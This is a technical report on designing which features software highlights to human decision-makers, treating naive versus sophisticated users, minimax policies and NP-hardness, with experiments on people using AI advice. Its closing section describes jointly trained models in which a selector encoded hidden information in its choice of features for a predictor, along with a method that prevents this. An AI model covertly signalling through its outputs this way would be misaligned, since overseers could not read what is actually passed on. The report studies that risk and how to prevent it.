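When Enke added an on-screen note telling participants to remember the numbers they could not see, neglect of those numbers fell by about half.

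The evidence on feedback is mixed. Enke gave 75 people six practice tasks and, after every two, told them the true averages and what they would have earned. They neglected the missing numbers as much as before. But Farina and colleagues' receivers became more sceptical over 30 rounds in many treatments. They had more practice, and after each round they saw every ball the sender could have shown. Enke's participants learned how wrong they were but did not see the numbers the computer had left out. If seeing the hidden evidence explains the different results, highlighting software could teach its users by occasionally showing them the whole file after they have given an estimate.

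### Naivety about advice from algorithms

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report experiments in which people made a related mistake with AI advice. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, which the researchers call naive advice weighting, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

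To see why averaging is a mistake, suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 from everything in the database, and the manager knows of a promotion, not in the database, that will add 20. The best prediction is 120. If the manager independently predicts 120 and then averages the two predictions, the result is 110, which includes only half of the promotion's effect. In two further experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, and training them to adjust its prediction only for what they alone knew reduced errors by 34%.

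Radiologists made a similar mistake. They gave the AI's information too little weight and did not account for its overlap with their own, according to an abstract by Agarwal and co-authors quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

These people misjudge what information the algorithm already has, whereas the naive human in the highlighting problem overlooks why the algorithm selected certain facts. Someone can make one mistake without the other, so a company should not estimate λ by measuring how much weight people give to advice.

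### A recommendation that people misunderstood

People can also misread a policy in ways that fit neither type. *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) tested a recommendation policy online with 2,600 people in groups of four. Each person chose one of two options, each with room for two people. They knew their own payoff from one option but only the probabilities of different payoffs from the other. A computer with information on everyone's payoffs recommended an option to each person, and everyone knew that the recommendations were meant to maximise the group's total payoff.

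In theory, people with no strong preference beforehand should follow the recommendation, because it raises their expected payoff. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that this also holds for risk-averse and altruistic people, provided they do not hold their initial beliefs too firmly. In the experiment, about 71.5% of people chose the recommended option. Even when individual and group interests agreed, too few people followed the recommendation for the policy to do better than telling people their payoffs.

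When the two interests conflicted, 38% of people followed a recommendation that was against their own interest. A few wanted to help the group, but most of this behaviour came from people whose mistakes on a comprehension quiz showed that they had misunderstood the game. The designers had checked the policy against several known departures from rational behaviour, but not against people misunderstanding it. A designer who considers only naive and sophisticated people could make the same oversight.

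### Estimating λ from a blank screen

A company can estimate λ for its own staff from cases where naive and sophisticated people should respond differently. In the earlier example, where the policy shows a licence only if the applicant has one, those cases are the blank screens. A sophisticated manager who sees a blank screen puts the probability of a licence at 0, while a naive manager puts it at 0.3.

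Suppose the average answer to a blank screen is 0.12. If every manager is either fully naive or fully sophisticated, then 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.12, so λ = 0.6. With 100 managers, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.05. But the average would also be 0.12 if every manager answered 0.12. Each would then be 40% naive, and the effective naive share would be 0.4², or 0.16. The company therefore needs the individual answers. Dividing each answer by 0.3 gives that manager's χ, and the mean of χ² across managers is the effective naive share.

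Random errors make this figure too high, because errors in either direction become positive when squared. The company can correct for this by showing each manager two blank screens, multiplying the two values of χ and averaging the products. If the errors on the two screens are unrelated, they cancel out on average. But this second figure is too low if managers are truly naive on some occasions and sophisticated on others, so the two figures give a range.

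The test also needs a control. A manager may answer 0 because they believe hardly any applicants have licences, without inferring anything from the blank screen. The company can ask the same manager about a similar applicant and explain that this time the software did not check for a licence. Both types should now answer 0.3. The difference between a manager's two answers shows how much they infer from the blank screen.

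A designer can learn less about λ from people's decisions than from the probabilities they state. If managers invite an applicant to interview whenever they think the probability of a licence is above 0.2, naive managers will invite applicants after a blank screen and sophisticated ones will not. If they require a probability above 0.5, neither type will invite them, so the designer will learn nothing about λ from their decisions.

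A company also can't learn λ from a fixed list, because naive and sophisticated people respond to it in the same way. In Case A, a company could show X₂ for years without learning how its managers would read the coded policy. Practice cases let it find out without putting real decisions at risk.

### Learning the type of one person

Software that serves the same manager repeatedly could learn that manager's type and choose a policy to match. Suppose a sophisticated manager answers "no licence" to 90% of blank screens and a naive manager to 10%. Each such answer multiplies the odds that the manager is sophisticated by nine. If the software starts with a probability of 0.5 that the manager is sophisticated, one such answer raises it to 0.9 and a second to 81/82, or about 0.988. That is just above the threshold in Case A, so the software would switch to the coded policy after two answers.

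This calculation assumes that the manager's type never changes, which Enke's results make doubtful. Suppose a mostly sophisticated manager reads one screen in ten naively. The probability of a sophisticated reading on the next screen is then 0.9, however many answers the software collects. The coded policy would do worse than always showing X₂, just as it does when one manager in ten is naive. The software also has to tell the manager when it changes the rule, because even a sophisticated manager who thinks an older rule is in use will draw the wrong conclusions from a display.

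In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) analyse how far to rely on a belief about another player's type. They compare a strategy's payoff with the best possible payoff against the player's true type. They call the largest shortfall the "missed opportunity" when the belief is correct and the "risk" when it may be wrong.

Their simplest example is matching pennies, where a player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the player believes that the opponent always plays heads. The player could trust this belief and play heads, or play safe by tossing the coin. Li and colleagues combine the two, giving weight t to the trusting strategy and 1 − t to the safe one. (They write λ for this weight, which has nothing to do with the share of sophisticated people.)

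If the belief is correct, the player wins t on average but could have won 1, so the missed opportunity is 1 − t. If the opponent instead always plays tails, the player loses t on average but could have won 1, so the risk is 1 + t. The two add up to 2, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other.

For a larger class of games, the paper constructs strategies whose missed opportunity is at most (1 − t)(μ − ν) and whose risk is at most (1 − t)(μ − ν) + tμη. Here μ is the largest payoff, in absolute value, that the player can get against any type, ν is the lowest payoff that a best response earns against any type, and η measures how much the two most different types differ. In matching pennies, μ = 1, ν = 0 and η = 2, which gives the same result as before. The bound on risk grows with η, so trusting a belief is more dangerous when the possible types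 behave very differently.

The same comparison applies to highlighting, even though a manager is not an opponent. Suppose the software classifies a manager as sophisticated. It uses the sophisticated-optimal policy for a fraction t of cases and the naive-optimal policy for the rest, and always discloses which one it is using. In Case A, the average shortfall is 0.25(1 − t) if the classification is correct and 10t if the manager is naive. Raising t from 0 to 0.1 therefore reduces the shortfall by 0.025 if the classification is correct, but increases it by 1 if the manager is naive. In Case B, the shortfalls are 25(1 − t) and 2.625t, so the software can set t = 1 with little risk.

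### Using decisions instead of types

A designer can also study how people's decisions respond to the software instead of classifying them as naive or sophisticated. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, do this for an algorithm that recommends hiring an applicant, recommends against it or makes no recommendation. For each applicant, they consider what the manager would decide in each case. They assume that a recommendation never pushes a manager in the opposite direction, so the manager's behaviour depends only on what the manager would decide without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one.

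However accurately an algorithm predicts an applicant's performance, its advice helps only if the manager would otherwise make a mistake and is willing to listen. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that, when a designer has data only on unassisted decisions, the algorithm should learn from people's mistakes as well as from how applicants turned out. This assumes that people are more likely to follow advice in cases they handle badly.

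In an online experiment testing the approach, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with the help of a randomly assigned algorithm. The best algorithm was one designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider assigning recommendations at random and measuring the results. A company could do the same with highlighting by giving different managers different display rules and comparing their average losses. This would show which rule has the lower weighted average loss without an estimate of λ, and the results would include people who are inconsistent or misunderstand the rule. Managers' estimates of missing facts are also easier to evaluate than hiring decisions, because the software can check them against the whole file, whereas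 nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

A trial of this kind compares only the rules it includes. To predict how people will respond to a new rule, the designer needs some model of behaviour, though the model need not divide people into two types. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how people responded to an AI's predictions in a fact-checking task, and used the results to predict how well other ways of dividing the work would perform. Their predictions were accurate for arrangements they had not used to fit the model. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who saw its full prediction. However, showing people the prediction barely improved on letting them judge the uncertain cases alone.

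## The worst-case objective, and when it reduces to designing for naive people

A designer who has no reliable estimate of λ can use the worst-case objective, choosing the policy σ that minimises the larger of the two risks, R^S(σ) and R^N(σ).

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, give a general reason to treat unknowns of this kind differently from others. They study decisions such as whether to offer a job-training programme, where the data limit the programme's effect to a range but cannot show where in that range it lies. More data will never change a prior over the range, so the prior's influence on the decision never fades. They therefore plan for the worst value in the range, and average over whatever the data can reveal. The worst-case objective for highlighting has the same structure. The designer averages each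 type's risk over cases, whose distribution can be learned from old files, and then plans for the worse-off type.

In the basic model, naive people are never better off on average than sophisticated ones. A worst-case designer can therefore minimise naive risk and, apart from ties, ignore sophisticated people.

### Why sophistication never raises the average loss

Guo and Spiess note that a sophisticated human always does at least as well as a naive one. To prove this, we can fix a policy σ and compare the two humans one signal at a time. The signal (I, x_I) comes from the cases that match the values on the screen and for which σ chooses the set I. Among these cases, the true probabilities are P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I), which are the sophisticated human's beliefs.

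Let a^S and a^N be the two humans' actions after this signal, and let ℓ(a, X) be the loss from action a in case X. The sophisticated human takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities. The naive human's action is another possible response to the same signal, so it cannot do better on average:

E[ℓ(a^S, X) | signal] ≤ E[ℓ(a^N, X) | signal]

Averaging both sides over all signals, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives the sophistication ordering:

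R^S(σ) ≤ R^N(σ) for every policy σ

The proof works for any loss function, so it covers hire-or-reject decisions as well as numerical estimates. But it only compares averages. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a sophisticated contestant switches doors and loses whenever the car is behind door 1, their first pick. A naive contestant who stayed would have won in that case. Switching is still better on average because it wins two times out of three.

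Under squared loss, the earlier calculation for partly naive people gives the size of the gap. The naive estimate adds its squared distance from the sophisticated one to the expected loss, so

R^N(σ) − R^S(σ) = average of ‖a^N − a^S‖²

where ‖a^N − a^S‖² is the squared distance between the two estimates. In the example with the licence and the reference, the estimates differ by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the screen does not show a licence. The average squared distance is 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, which is the gap between the two risks of 0.126 and 0.063.

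The gap is zero when the two estimates agree after every signal, which can happen even if the policy adapts to the case. In an example from Guo and Spiess, two independent features each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the screen has room for one. The naive-optimal policy shows whichever value is further from zero. A sophisticated human infers that the hidden value is closer to zero than the visible one. But the hidden value is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best estimate of it is zero, the same as the naive estimate, and both types have a risk of about 0.36.

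With other loss functions, the gap can be zero even when the two humans' estimates differ. Suppose a manager interviews an applicant only if the probability that the applicant has a licence is above 0.5. A sophisticated manager who puts it at 0 and a naive manager who puts it at 0.3 both decide not to interview, so they have the same loss.

The proof assumes that the sophisticated human minimises the same loss as the designer, starts from the correct prior P, and knows the policy σ. The last two assumptions make this person's beliefs equal to the true probabilities, and the first means that acting on those beliefs minimises the designer's loss. If any of the three fails, sophisticated people can do worse than naive ones.

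By contrast, the proof assumes only that the naive human sees the same signal and has the same actions available as the sophisticated one, and nothing about how the naive human reasons. Sophisticated people therefore do at least as well as anyone else who sees only the signal, including the participants in Enke's experiments who seemed to forget about the missing numbers altogether.

### From the ordering to the naive-optimal policy

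The reduction to minimising naive risk, which Guo and Spiess state in one sentence, now follows directly. If R^S(σ) ≤ R^N(σ) for every policy, then

max{R^S(σ), R^N(σ)} = R^N(σ) for every policy

The worst-case objective and the naive risk are then the same function of σ, so a policy is minimax if and only if it is naive-optimal.

On the graph with R^N on the horizontal axis and R^S on the vertical axis, the ordering puts every policy on or below the diagonal, so a policy's worst-case risk is its horizontal position. The designer picks the point furthest to the left, regardless of its height. In both Case A and Case B, that point is the policy of always showing X₂.

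Minimax problems are usually harder than this. The commuter in the earlier example has a higher loss in rain when cycling or taking public transport, but a higher loss in sun when driving, so neither kind of weather is always worse. Public transport and driving both have a maximum loss of 5. The commuter can do better by choosing between them at random. Taking public transport with probability 0.4 and driving with probability 0.6 gives an average loss of 3.8 in both rain and sun.

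A highlighting designer cannot gain from choosing a policy at random, because the resulting naive risk is an average of the policies' naive risks and cannot be below the lowest of them.

### A weaker condition is enough

The ordering covers every policy, but the designer only needs it to hold at one. If sophisticated people do no worse than naive people under some naive-optimal policy σ^N, then σ^N is minimax. This is an original deduction, since Guo and Spiess state only the stronger condition. Let σ be any other policy. Then:

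1. R^S(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ^N), by assumption, so the worst-case risk of σ^N is R^N(σ^N).
2. R^N(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ), because σ^N is naive-optimal.
3. R^N(σ) ≤ max{R^S(σ), R^N(σ)}, because neither of two numbers can exceed the larger one.

Together, these show that no policy has a lower worst-case risk than σ^N.

The deduction is a special case of a textbook theorem that Hoff (2013) proves in the lecture notes *Minimax estimation*. If a rule is minimax over some of the possible states, and including the others does not raise its maximum risk, then it is minimax over all of them.

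Hoff applies the theorem to estimating the mean of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, and four observations add up to T, the minimax estimate is (T + 1)/6, and its expected squared error is 1/36 whatever the true mean. A quantity that can also take values in between varies less around the same mean, so the estimate's expected squared error is at most 1/36. The estimate is therefore also minimax when the quantity can take any value between 0 and 1. Similarly, a highlighting designer can solve the problem for naive people and then check that sophisticated people do no worse under the solution.

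The weaker condition can hold even when the full ordering fails. Suppose the sophisticated managers in Case B know that the adaptive policy is a code but read it backwards, thinking the screen shows X₁ when one feature is high and the other is low. They get the missing feature wrong every time, and their risk is 110.5, compared with 27.625 for naive managers. Always showing X₂ is still minimax, because it gives both types a risk of 25.

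The condition is easy to check when the naive-optimal policy is a fixed list and people know that it is fixed. Both types then hold the same beliefs, so if they share a loss function, they have the same risk, even when they share a mistaken prior.

Under the weaker condition alone, every minimax policy is naive-optimal, but a naive-optimal policy may not be minimax if sophisticated people do badly under it. A policy can also be both naive-optimal and minimax when the condition fails. For example, if the only two policies have risks (R^N, R^S) of (1, 2) and (3, 3), the first is both, even though sophisticated people do worse than naive people under it.

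### The least favourable share

At λ = 0, the weighted average λR^S + (1 − λ)R^N is the naive risk, R^N. A worst-case designer therefore makes the same choice as one who is certain that everyone is naive, apart from how they break ties.

Statisticians often find minimax rules by looking for what Hoff calls the least favourable prior, the one under which the best rule has the highest average risk. In the highlighting problem, V(λ) is the lowest average risk at a share λ. It never exceeds the lowest worst-case risk, because an average of two numbers is never above the larger one.

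Under the ordering, each policy's sophisticated risk is no higher than its naive risk. Raising λ shifts weight from the naive risk to the sophisticated risk, so it cannot raise any policy's average risk, and V(λ), the minimum over all policies, cannot rise either. V(λ) is therefore highest at λ = 0, where it equals the lowest naive risk. This is also the lowest worst-case risk, because each policy's worst-case risk is its naive risk.

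This fits a theorem in Siva Balakrishnan's *Lecture 17* (2019), from a statistics course. If a rule minimises average risk under some prior, and its risk in every state is at most that average, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. When the prior puts all its weight on the naive type, the average risk is R^N(σ^N), so the theorem requires R^S(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ^N), which is the same weaker condition as before.

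Other shares can be least favourable too. In Case A, V stays at 0.25 until λ reaches 0.976, so every share up to that point is least favourable. If the true share is in this range, a designer loses nothing on average by planning for the worst case. In the example with the licence and the reference, only λ = 0 is least favourable. The adaptive policy there is naive-optimal and has a lower risk for sophisticated people than for naive people, so V falls as soon as λ rises above 0.

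For the commuter, the least favourable prior is a 40% chance of sun. Public transport and driving then both have an average loss of 3.8, the same as the worst-case loss from choosing between them at random.

The link between averages and worst cases is clearest when the problem is treated as a game. A designer chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary chooses the type of human to make the loss as large as possible. *Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) compares two orders of play. If the designer moves first and the adversary sees the policy, the result is the lowest worst-case risk. If the adversary moves first and the designer knows the share of each type, the result is the highest value of V. The designer never does worse by moving second.

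The two results are equal if each player's choice is the best response to the other's. A naive human and the policy σ^N form such a pair. If the human is naive, the designer cannot reduce the loss by changing the policy. If the policy is σ^N, the adversary cannot increase the loss by sending a sophisticated human instead. In symbols,

R^S(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ) for every policy σ

Mathematicians call this a saddle point, because the middle of a saddle is the lowest point along the horse's back and the highest point from side to side. R^N(σ^N) is the highest risk across types when the policy is fixed at σ^N, and the lowest risk across policies when the type is fixed as naive.

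A saddle point protects against the worst type, but it may have a high average risk if that type is rare. Siva Balakrishnan warns that minimax rules can be too pessimistic, because the worst-case risk may be far above the average risk under a milder prior. In Case B with λ = 0.9, always showing X₂ has an average risk of 25, compared with about 2.76 for the adaptive policy.

### Choosing among tied policies

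The reduction does not determine which policy to use when several have the same naive risk, as in Guo and Spiess's example where each feature is either 0 or B. The naive loss is B²/4 whichever feature the screen shows, and showing nothing doubles it, so every policy that always shows exactly one feature is naive-optimal.

There are 16 such policies, because the designer can choose either feature in each of the four states. For sophisticated people, they differ widely:

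| Policy | Number of policies | R^N | R^S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the same feature in every state | 2 | B²/4 | B²/4 |
| Reveals the hidden feature in two of the four states | 12 | B²/4 | B²/8 |
| Reveals the hidden feature in every state | 2 | B²/4 | 0 |

Guo and Spiess get a price of simplicity of B²/4 here because they choose the policy that always shows X₁, which is one of the two worst of the 16 policies for sophisticated people. The policy they give as optimal for sophisticated people is also optimal for naive people, and choosing it instead would have made the price of simplicity zero.

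A worst-case designer should therefore add a second step and choose the naive-optimal policy with the lowest R^S. Under the ordering, this does not raise the worst-case risk, which is the same for all naive-optimal policies. It also ensures that no other policy is at least as good for both types and better for one. Any such policy would also be naive-optimal and have a lower R^S, so the designer would have chosen it in the second step.

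Hoff shows that a minimax rule cannot have this defect if it is the only one, because any other rule that was at least as good in every state would also be minimax. When there are several minimax rules, some may have it. For example, when three or more averages are estimated at once from data that follow a bell curve, the sample averages are minimax, but some other estimators never have a higher total risk and sometimes have a lower one.

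One of Guo and Spiess's algorithms shows the features that differ most from their averages. If two features differ equally, it shows the one that comes first in the list, which gives sophisticated people extra information. In the example with the licence and the reference, a tie occurs when an applicant has both. R^S is 0.063 if the policy always shows the licence in that case, and about 0.074 if it chooses at random, because seeing a reference then no longer rules out a licence. R^N is 0.126 either way.

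*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a similar two-step rule for persuasion. A sender chooses what to disclose without knowing what else the receiver might learn. The sender first finds every disclosure policy with the best guaranteed payoff, then chooses the one among these with the highest expected payoff under a "conjecture", the sender's best guess about the situation.

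Their example is a prosecutor who wants the longest possible sentence. Half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter are guilty of a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. The sentence rises with the probability of a felony, and reaches its maximum when a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. The prosecutor expects to be the only source of information, but a hostile witness might reveal more. If sentences range from 2 to 10 years, the average sentences are:

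| What the prosecutor discloses | Guaranteed average (years) | Average if there is no witness (years) |
|---|---|---|
| The full truth | 3 | 3 |
| Whether the defendant is guilty, but not of which crime | 3 | 5 |
| "Innocent" for half of the innocent defendants, "guilty" for everyone else | 0 | 7.5 |

The last policy is best if there is no witness, but it barely persuades the judge to convict. A hostile witness could occasionally confirm a felony and otherwise stay silent. The silence would then lower the probability of guilt to just below 2/3, and the judge would acquit nearly everyone. The first two policies do equally well in the worst case, so the prosecutor should choose the second, which does better if there is no witness. Disclosing the full truth, like always showing X₁ in the highlighting example, is optimal in the worst case, but another policy is just as safe and sometimes better.

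The second step is simpler in highlighting because it needs no conjecture. Once the designer has minimised the naive risk, the only other risk in the model is the sophisticated risk.

Dworczak and Pavan also consider a sender who maximises a weighted average of the worst-case payoff and the expected payoff under the conjecture. Under a mild condition on the expected payoff, this sender chooses the same policies as one who follows the two steps, as long as the weight on the worst case exceeds some threshold below one.

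Something similar holds for highlighting when there are finitely many cases, and so finitely many policies. Any policy that is not naive-optimal has a naive risk at least some fixed amount above the minimum. If λ is positive but small enough, no benefit to sophisticated people can make up for this, so a designer who minimises the weighted average will choose a naive-optimal policy and use R^S to break ties. This holds for positive λ below 0.095 in Case B and below 0.976 in Case A.

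### When the tie is only approximate

Breaking ties well removes the loss to sophisticated people only if the tie is exact. Case B takes the tied example with B = 10 and changes the second feature's values to 0 or 11, so the policies no longer tie. Always showing X₂ is then the only naive-optimal policy, and the second step has no other policy to choose. This policy gives sophisticated people a risk of 25, when another policy would give them zero, and it lowers naive people's risk by only 2.625 compared with that other policy.

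An even smaller difference has the same effect. If the second feature is 0 or 10.01, the adaptive policy raises the naive risk by about 0.025. A worst-case designer still rejects it, giving up a reduction of 25 in R^S to avoid an increase of 0.025 in R^N. A designer who minimises the weighted average would prefer the adaptive policy if just over one manager in a thousand were sophisticated.

The minimised worst-case risk is 25 in all three versions of the example, so it does not show that R^S has jumped from 0 to 25.

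The designer can avoid this jump if there is evidence that nobody is fully naive. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) considers a similar restriction for a sender who is unsure of a receiver's preferences. The sender plans for the worst case within a limited set of preferences, typically those close to a best guess. In highlighting, the designer could limit how naive people might be. Suppose people range from fully sophisticated to partly naive, and the highest weight that anyone puts on the naive estimate is c. Under squared loss, the worst-off person is the one with weight c, whose risk is

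(1 − c²)R^S(σ) + c²R^N(σ)

It follows from the earlier formula for partly naive people that the worst-case objective is a weighted average with λ = 1 − c². In Case B, the designer should use the adaptive policy if c is below about 0.95. In Case A, the coded policy is better only if c is below about 0.16.

Enke's results suggest that full naivety may be hard to rule out in practice. If even one fully naive person might use the software, c is 1 and the worst-case designer minimises the naive risk.

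## Computing the designs, and a test on housing data

The policy that minimises naive risk is also much easier to compute. Cases A and B have only four states each, so a designer can find the best policy for either type by hand. A real tool has to handle dozens of features and thousands of cases. At that scale, a designer can still find the naive-optimal policy exactly if the screen has room for only a few features, but no known method is both fast and certain to find the sophisticated-optimal one.

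### Why naive risk is easy to minimise

A naive human responds to the values on the screen in the same way whatever the policy is. Let L^N(I; x) be this person's loss in case x when the screen shows the set I. The naive risk is then

R^N(σ) = Σ P(x) L^N(σ(x); x), summed over all cases x

Each case has its own term in the sum, and the designer can make each term as small as possible without affecting the others. Guo and Spiess do this by enumeration. For each case x, their algorithm takes four steps:

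1. List every set of at most k features, including the empty set.
2. Work out what a naive human would believe and do after seeing each set.
3. Compare that action with the true case to find the loss.
4. Show the set with the lowest loss.

With 43 features, there are 13,288 sets to try per case when k = 3, but about 2.7 billion when k = 10. For a fixed k, the total work grows in proportion to the number of cases, and roughly in proportion to the number of features raised to the power k. This is polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The calculation assumes that the naive human's response to each set is quick to work out.

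### Why sophisticated risk is hard to minimise

For a sophisticated person, changing the display in one state can change the loss in another. In Case A, the coded policy shows X₂ = 0 only in state (0, 0), so a sophisticated person who sees it knows that X₁ is 0. Suppose the designer also shows X₂ in state (1, 0). The screen in state (0, 0) looks the same, but a sophisticated person can no longer tell the two states apart, so they estimate X₁ as 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25 in both. A naive person's loss in state (0, 0) is 0.25 before and after the change.

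The designer therefore has to compare whole policies. With four states and three possible displays (X₁, X₂ or nothing), enumeration takes 4 × 3 = 12 calculations for naive people and a comparison of 3⁴ = 81 policies for sophisticated people. With 100 states, the numbers are 300 and about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the screen has room for one feature and every feature is yes-or-no. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

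The proof starts from 2-means clustering, the problem of splitting a list of points into two groups so that the total squared distance from each point to its group's average is as small as possible. For the numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6, the best split is {0, 1} and {5, 6}, with a total of 1. The problem becomes hard when each point has many coordinates. Aloise, Deshpande and Hansen (2009), in *NP-hardness of Euclidean sum-of-squares clustering*, point out that a proof of this published in 2004 was invalid, and give a short new one.

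The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta gives another proof in *The hardness of k-means clustering* (2008). It starts from a logic puzzle made up of clauses with three statements each. The solver has to decide which statements are true so that every clause has at least one true statement and one false one. Dasgupta turns every statement and its negation into points, with distances chosen so that the best split separates each statement from its negation and divides each clause, if any split can do both. A good enough split therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

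Guo and Spiess show how to turn any 2-means problem into a highlighting problem. For 16 points, the construction goes as follows:

1. Each point becomes a case with six yes-or-no features. The first two are 0, and the other four contain a binary number that identifies the point.
2. The screen can show nothing, or any one of the six features with a value of 0 or 1, which makes 13 possible signals. The construction reserves two of them, "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 2 is 0", for the points.
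3. There are 11 extra cases, one for each of the other signals. The first two features are both 1 in these cases, so the screen can never show a reserved signal for them.
4. In each extra case, the human has a very large loss unless they take the one action that suits that case. In a case that stands for a point, the human should name a location, and the loss is its squared distance from the point.

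An extra case cannot share a signal with any other case, because no single action would avoid the large loss in both. The 11 extra cases therefore use up 11 signals, and the 16 points have to share the two reserved ones. The designer can only choose how to split the points into two groups, one for each reserved signal. A sophisticated human responds to each signal with the average of its group. The lowest possible R^S is therefore the lowest 2-means total divided by 27, the number of cases. A fast algorithm for highlighting would therefore also solve 2-means.

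The two reserved signals have the same literal meaning. A naive human who sees either one learns that the case stands for a point, but not which point. The only difficulty is deciding what a sophisticated human should learn from the choice between the two signals.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, so a particular company's problem may be easier. Dasgupta notes that 2-means can be solved in polynomial time when the number of coordinates is fixed, so the hard instances in the highlighting construction are ones where the human's action has many parts. The construction also relies on an artificial loss function with very large penalties, so it does not show whether the problem is equally hard when the human estimates the features under squared loss.

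### What happens when the designer mixes policies

The two risks also behave differently when the display is partly random. Let σ(I | x) be the probability that the screen shows the set I in case x. The naive risk is the sum of P(x)σ(I | x)L^N(I; x) over all cases and sets. This sum is linear in σ(I | x), so a secret coin toss between two policies only averages their naive risks.

The sophisticated risk is concave. For each signal, a sophisticated human takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Each action's expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. The R^S of a secret mixture of two policies is therefore at least the average of their individual R^S values.

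The difference can be large, as in Case B. Swapping X₁ and X₂ in the adaptive policy gives a reverse code that works just as well for sophisticated people, so R^S is zero under either code. If the tool secretly tosses a coin to choose the code for each applicant, the human learns nothing from the choice of feature, and R^S rises to 27.625. R^N is 27.625 under both codes and under the mixture.

At least one policy with the lowest R^S uses no randomness, because R^S is concave and so has a minimum at a corner of the set of policies. But there may be very many corners, and a designer who improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at a mediocre corner where every small change raises R^S.

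Guo and Spiess use an iterative search for the earlier example in which two features follow bell curves. The search starts from some rule for how the human estimates the hidden feature. It finds the best display for each case, then the best estimates for those displays, and repeats both steps. The resulting policy has a sophisticated risk of about 0.28, compared with 0.36 under the naive-optimal policy. It divides the cases into an intricate pattern of regions, and Guo and Spiess describe it only as an approximation of the optimum.

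### Mixed populations

The hardness theorem covers λ = 1, where everyone is sophisticated, and Guo and Spiess state no result for shares between 0 and 1. The nearest published result is in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), where a sender tries to persuade a receiver whose payoffs depend on a hidden type. The sender knows only the probability of each type. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the sender's best payoff. The problem becomes tractable if the sender can ask the receiver to report their type and offer a menu with one policy for each type. But the receiver's types differ in what they want, whereas naive and sophisticated people differ in how they interpret a screen. A similar menu for highlighting would require naive people to know that they are naive.

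The clustering construction extends to mixed populations, by an argument that is original to this report. After either reserved signal, a naive human knows only that the case stands for a point, so they name the average of all the points. The naive loss in these cases is the same however the designer splits the points, so the 2-means split again minimises λR^S + (1 − λ)R^N.

The designer must also have no reason to abandon the separate signals for the extra cases in order to help naive people. Three adjustments ensure this:

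1. The large loss is bigger when λ is smaller, so that confusing sophisticated people always costs more than it could save naive people in the cases that stand for points.
2. Each binary digit takes each value for at least two points. A naive human who sees a digit, or a blank screen, then always bets that the case stands for a point.
3. One extra case is slightly more likely than the others, and its signal is "feature 1 is 1". A naive human who sees this signal guesses that case.

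Naive people then get exactly one of the extra cases right, the most that any arrangement allows. The problem is therefore NP-hard for every fixed λ above zero. At λ = 0, enumeration gives an exact solution when k is fixed, and under the sophistication ordering it also solves the worst-case problem. Enumeration does not help with the second step, choosing the tied policy with the lowest R^S, because that again requires comparing whole policies.

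Results on persuasion suggest that even a nearly optimal policy may be hard to compute, although the sender and receiver in those problems want different things. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) study a sender who can show only evidence that is true of the case, such as a candidate's grades. They prove that even rough approximation is NP-hard in general, with a gap from the optimum that grows with the number of cases. In *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) report that limiting the number of messages makes it NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the optimum.

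In *Explainable Information Design*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) restrict the designer to simple policies that cut a scale into intervals and send one message for each. Finding the best such policy is still NP-hard, but for a broad class of payoffs a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees at least half of the optimal value. Guo and Spiess's theorem on highlighting covers only the exact optimum and does not address approximations.

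### Codes that arise by accident

A code can arise without anyone solving the optimisation problem. Machine-learning researchers often train two models together: a selector that picks a few features of each case, and a predictor that sees only those features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the models were trained to recognise images of digits. The selector showed the predictor only one pixel per image, yet the predictor achieved the best possible accuracy. The selector had learned to encode its guess of the digit in its choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to read the code, as a sophisticated human would.

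This is a problem for anyone who wants the selected features to explain the prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes judging a selection by how well the displayed values alone predict the outcome. A selector then can't raise its score by encoding information in its choice of features, because the test uses only their values, as a naive human would.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids such codes exactly when the probability of showing a set of features depends only on the values of those features. Naive and sophisticated people then draw the same conclusions, as they do under Grünwald and Halpern's condition of coarsening at random. The proposed method selects features over several rounds. It bases each choice only on the values it has already selected, and it never removes a feature.

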